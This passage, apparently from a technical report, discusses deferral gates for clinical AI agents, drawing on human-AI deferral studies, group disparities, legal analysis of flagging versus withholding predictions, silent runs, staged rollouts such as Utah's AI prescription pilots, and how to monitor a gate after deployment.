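Experience with decision-support tools may help clinicians handle deferral. Under deferral, missed treatments rose from 30% to 43% among clinicians who had never used such a tool in practice, and from 35% to 37% among those who had. The study was too small to test this difference, and the experienced group was also older and included more physicians.

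Deferral still looks worthwhile across all predictions, because accurate predictions helped. On the other 107 predictions, which everyone in the AI groups saw, treatment accuracy was 76% without AI and 83% in the deferral group. Weighting the two sets by size gives an overall accuracy of about 73% without AI, 75% with every prediction shown and 77% with deferral. But Jabbour and colleagues point out that undertreatment may do more harm than overtreatment in respiratory failure. These averages don't account for that, because they count both errors equally.

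On the example ward, the entropy gate deferred 160 deteriorating patients in ten days, and the gate that pages only at a predicted risk of 90% deferred 74. If the message made staff miss an extra 11 in every 100, as in this study, they would miss about 18 more patients with the entropy gate and about eight more with the paging gate. A screen that lists each deferred condition as "not assessed" and prompts staff for a decision on it might prevent some of these misses, but the study didn't test one.

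### Deferred wildlife photographs

An earlier experiment found that a deferral message improved people's decisions. Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, asked 198 people online to say whether photographs from automatic cameras in the Serengeti contained an animal. Each person judged 80 photographs that the AI had found too uncertain to decide. The researchers varied whether the person saw a note that the AI had deferred, the AI's prediction, both or neither. Accuracy was:

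| | Prediction hidden | Prediction shown |
|---|---|---|
| No mention of deferral | 58.4% | about 56% |
| Note that the AI deferred | 61.9% | about 59% |

(The two figures in the right-hand column follow from the published averages.)

Bondi and colleagues think people took the note as a sign that a photograph was difficult, so they concentrated harder. Showing the prediction did harm because wrong predictions influenced people more than right ones. Without the note, a right prediction raised accuracy by 5.1 percentage points and a wrong one lowered it by 8.7. The photographs the AI got wrong tended to be hard for people too, so people were less sure of their own answers on them.

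The results of the two experiments are compatible. In the wildlife study, people answered a single yes-or-no question about the photographs, so when the prediction was hidden they had nothing else from the AI to look at. Clinicians could still see scores for the patient's other conditions. The wildlife study also reports accuracy without separating missed animals from false sightings, so the same shift towards misses could have occurred there. People saw all four kinds of message mixed together, so its comparison condition wasn't free of AI. Bondi and colleagues doubt that their specific results will hold for other tasks or for experts.

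### One cut-off, different groups

A single cut-off can defer some groups of patients much more often than others. Suppose 900 of the ward's patients have long records and 100 are new to the hospital. Because the classifier has less information about the newcomers, it gives many of them a risk close to the ward's average of 2%, which is above the 1.6% at which the agent requests an infallible recheck. If the agent defers 5% of the patients with long records and 40% of the newcomers, it requests 45 rechecks for the first group and 40 for the second, so newcomers receive nearly half the rechecks although they are only a tenth of the ward.

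An entropy gate would instead accept the same newcomers as confidently stable, because a risk of 2% has an entropy of only 0.14 bits, even though the classifier has almost no information about them. Whether deferral helps or burdens the newcomers depends on what follows it. Extra nurse visits may protect them, but if deferral leads staff to miss more treatments, the newcomers will bear most of the harm.

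Equal deferral rates would not prove that a gate is safe for everyone, because the gate may fail to defer the patients it gets wrong. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (Jones, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) showed this on five datasets of photographs, text and chest X-rays. Average accuracy rose on all five as the classifier abstained more, but accuracy for the worst group rose less than for the others or fell. On a dataset of sentence pairs, abstaining on half the cases raised the worst group's accuracy from 65% to 75% and the next-worst group's from 77% to 95%. On a dataset of celebrity photographs, the worst group's accuracy fell.

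The X-ray task was to detect fluid around the lungs. Doctors often treat this with a chest tube, so a classifier can learn to rely on the tube and become confident that patients without one are healthy. Patients with fluid but no tube matter most, since they may be untreated. Suppose there are 100 of them, and the classifier is confidently wrong about 30, confidently right about 20 and unsure about 50, of whom it gets 30 right. Its accuracy is 50% if it answers for everyone. If it abstains on the 50 unsure cases, its accuracy on the rest is 40% (20 of 50), because 30 of the 50 answers it withholds would have been right.

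Jones and colleagues found that abstention helped every group when they first trained the classifier to be about equally accurate across groups. That training requires knowing which group each example belongs to. A hospital that buys its classifier can at least measure deferrals and missed detections separately for each group it can identify.

### Withholding a prediction or flagging it

A gate can also show an uncertain prediction with a warning. *Unequal Uncertainty* (Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) compares how British law would treat this design and one that withholds the prediction. It analyses two hypothetical uses, loan decisions and estimating whether an offender will reoffend, and includes no experiment. In both designs, a prediction is uncertain if its entropy reaches a cut-off. The lender or judge then either doesn't see the prediction or sees it with a yellow flag.

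They consider direct discrimination unlikely in either design, because entropy is not a close enough proxy for race, sex or another protected characteristic. The greater legal risk is indirect discrimination, in which a rule that applies to everyone puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage. If the data on a group are sparse or biased, withholding sends its members more often into a separate process that is slower and less consistent between officials. The organization would then have to justify the rule as a proportionate way to reduce errors, which would be hard when it could have recalibrated the model, set different cut-offs for different groups or used a flag.

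Sargeant and colleagues consider a flag legally preferable because it keeps everyone in the same process and preserves the information in the prediction. They leave open whether it leads to better decisions. They worry most that when the prediction leans towards approval, a lender who sees the flag will refuse the loan out of prejudice or dislike of uncertainty. They cite evidence from Angelova and colleagues that most human overrides are no better than random or favor groups that already have an advantage.

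One version of the wildlife experiment came close to testing a flag by showing the prediction along with the note that the AI had deferred. Accuracy was about three points lower than with the note alone. But the researchers had chosen photographs on which the AI was right exactly half the time, so its predictions contained no useful information. The predictions that Jabbour's team withheld were worse than no prediction. Neither study tested predictions that are uncertain but still helpful.

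A ward has many ambiguous cases. A calibrated risk of 40% has an entropy of 0.97 bits, close to the maximum, but the risk is also 20 times the ward's average risk. A nurse who sees "40%, uncertain" therefore knows far more than one who sees no score. It makes sense to show a calibrated score and flag it as uncertain when the case is ambiguous, and to withhold the score when missing or unfamiliar data have made it meaningless.

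### The silent run

Monitoring begins before the agent pages anyone. In a silent run, like that of COMPOSER-LLM, staff see none of the agent's output, so the team can count false triggers and missed detections knowing that no page affected the outcomes. Testing on old records has the same advantage, but it can hide problems such as laboratory results that arrive hours later than their timestamps suggest.

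The run needs about 250 deteriorations, or roughly 13 days on the ward, to measure a sensitivity of about 80% to within five percentage points. A longer run would cover weekends, staff changes and some of the seasonal variation. The team should also record when staff first acted on each patient, because a page that arrives after the doctor has ordered treatment is correct but doesn't help. Early tests of the Epic sepsis model showed how much this timing can matter.

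A silent run raises an ethical problem if someone watches the scores as they arrive. A researcher who sees a risk of 90% can't reasonably ignore it, but calling the ward would spoil the measurement. The team can avoid this by analyzing each day's records only after the outcomes are known. Alternatively, it can agree in advance on a high risk threshold above which the researcher must call the ward, and count those patients separately.

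### Staged release

A silent run can't show how staff will respond, so the next step is to let the agent act on a small scale under close review. If several wards will eventually use it, the hospital can choose their starting dates at random. The wards still waiting then serve as a comparison group, which the UCSD sepsis study lacked.

*Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, Becker's Hospital Review, October 2026) describes a pilot in which an AI from Nolla Health writes first prescriptions for acne. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions after they are made up to the 500th patient, and then checks a weekly sample. Review loosens according to how many patients the AI has treated, not how uncertain it is about a particular patient, so it is a safeguard around the whole system rather than an uncertainty gate.

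The number of patients reviewed limits what the reviewers can learn. If they find no serious error in the first 100 patients, the true rate could still be as high as 3% (at 95% confidence). After 500 patients without one, it could still be as high as 0.6%. That may be acceptable for a low-risk treatment such as acne cream. A hospital should decide what error rate it will accept before it chooses the number of patients for each stage.

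The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) gives the pilot 12 months from launch. It requires the company to have a plan for monitoring risks, provides for outside auditors, and bars the company from disclaiming liability for harm caused by the AI's outputs. It also says it is not an endorsement by the state.

An earlier Utah pilot, in which an AI from Doctronic renews existing prescriptions, has similar stages. Stanford FSI's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* describes physicians reviewing the first 250 patients in real time and the next 1,000 afterwards, with automatic referral of complex cases. Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now* reports that the first 250 are counted separately for each class of drug, and that reviewers later check a random sample of about 10%. Counting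 each class separately is safer because a good record with common drugs is weak evidence of how the AI will handle rare ones.

A 10% sample will catch frequent errors quickly but can miss rare ones. If the AI renews 1,000 prescriptions a month and 1% are wrong, reviewers checking about 100 have a 37% chance of finding no errors that month. Who does the checking also matters. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the AI generally agreed with physicians in its first five months, but the physicians worked for Doctronic, and the state has started an independent review.

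### Tracking the gate in use

Once the agent is running, the team can compare its results with those of the silent run. Take the gate that pages at a predicted risk of 90%, requests a recheck at 8% or 40% and stays silent at 1%. Its starting values would be:

| Measure | Starting value | When a change becomes visible |
|---|---|---|
| Deferral rate | 55 of 1,000 patients a day, or 5.5% | The same day |
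| False alarms per patient-hour | 0.00006 | Within weeks, as false pages are rare |
| Missed detections among silent cases | 4 of 935 a day, or 0.4% | Within days or weeks, once outcomes are known |
| Calibration near the action threshold | 4% observed for a prediction of 8% | About six weeks, to within one percentage point |

The deferral rate is the best early warning because it can be measured before outcomes are known. If patients were independent, chance alone would keep deferrals between about 40 and 70 on most days. A jump to 90 a day that lasts several days suggests that a laboratory feed has failed or that the ward is admitting different kinds of patients. The share of hours that COMPOSER labels indeterminate can serve the same purpose. A sudden fall in deferrals should also be investigated, since a software update that fills in missing results with normal values would make every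 patient look safe.

False alarms per patient-hour can fall without any benefit to staff. The original ward agent sent 49 false pages a day, or 0.002 per patient-hour. The gate in the table sends 1.4 a day but requests about 48 rechecks of patients who stay stable, so staff still make about 49 visits a day to stable patients. These visits take less time if a nurse makes them instead of the response team, but whoever monitors the gate should report both false pages and visits to stable patients.

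Missed detections among silent cases are easy to count if they end in a transfer to intensive care or a death. Missed sepsis is harder to count because a patient whom nobody suspects of having it may never get the tests that would reveal it. A clinician can review a random sample of silent cases, but at a miss rate of 0.4%, reviewing 20 a week would find one miss about every 12 weeks. Sampling more heavily where misses are likely is more efficient. The team could review one in ten of the cases near the threshold or with unfamiliar data, and one in 100 of the rest. To estimate the total, the team would then count each miss found in the first group as ten and each miss found in the second as 100.

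The team needs to know what people did after each deferral. Sargeant and colleagues recommend recording the entropy of each prediction, whether it triggered a flag or was withheld, and whether the person agreed with it and why. On a ward, the log should also show whether the recheck happened, how long it took and what happened to the patient. The team could then check whether staff miss more deteriorations after a deferral than they did during the silent run.

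British public bodies have a legal duty to look for differences between groups before and during use. Sargeant and colleagues cite a ruling that South Wales Police breached this duty by failing to investigate whether its facial recognition software was biased, although nobody had proved that it was.

The team should decide in advance which changes will send the agent back to silent mode, and should repeat the silent run after any change to the model, the cut-off or the way the hospital records its data.

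### When a successful page looks like a false one

When a page leads to treatment that prevents a deterioration, the records count it as a false trigger. Suppose the response team prevents half of the 16 deteriorations a day that the original ward agent catches:

| | True performance | What the records show |
|---|---|---|
| Paged patients who deteriorate | 16 of 65 | 8 of 65 |
| Positive predictive value | 25% | 12% |
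| Sensitivity | 16 of 20, or 80% | 8 of 12, or 67% |

When the team responds well to pages, fewer patients deteriorate, which makes the agent's predictions look too high. Recalibrating on these records is then harmful. Suppose a group of patients has an 8% risk of deteriorating without pages, and pages cut the rate to 4%. If the team lowers the prediction to 4%, it falls below the 5% action threshold, so the agent stops paging for these patients and the rate returns to 8%. The silent run is the last record of outcomes unaffected by pages, so the team should keep it and hesitate to recalibrate on later records. It becomes less useful as patients and treatments change.

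Random audits can correct part of the error. Reviewers read a sample of charts, some with pages and some without, only up to the point where the agent decided. Without seeing the score, the page or the outcome, they judge whether the patient needed attention. The review of COMPOSER-LLM's false alerts suggests that an outcome-based count can misclassify many of them. An audit withholds nothing from patients and takes only the reviewers' time. But reviewers can disagree, and they can't know whether a patient would have recovered without help.

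If the agent withholds a random share of its pages, the deterioration rate among those patients estimates the untreated risk, and comparing it with the rate among paged patients shows how much the pages help. The ward would need about 100 patients without a page to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 25% deteriorating without a page and 12% with one. Withholding one page in ten, it would reach that number in 16 days. About 12 of those 100 patients would deteriorate when a page would have prevented it.

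That is a lot of harm to accept if the hospital already has good reason to believe that the pages work. It is easier to defend when the benefit is in doubt, an ethics committee has approved the trial, and staff continue their normal checks. The harm also depends on which pages the agent withholds. At a cost ratio of 19, withholding a page for a patient with a 90% risk does as much expected harm as sending 17 unnecessary pages. At a risk of 8% the equivalent is 0.6 pages, and at the 5% threshold it is zero, because paging and not paging are equally good there. A trial should therefore withhold pages only for patients close to the threshold, although it will then show little about how much pages help the sickest patients.

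The agent can also send pages about a few randomly chosen patients just below the threshold. This takes staff time and adds slightly to alert fatigue, but no patient loses a warning. Comparing these patients with similar ones the agent didn't send pages about shows whether the threshold is too high.
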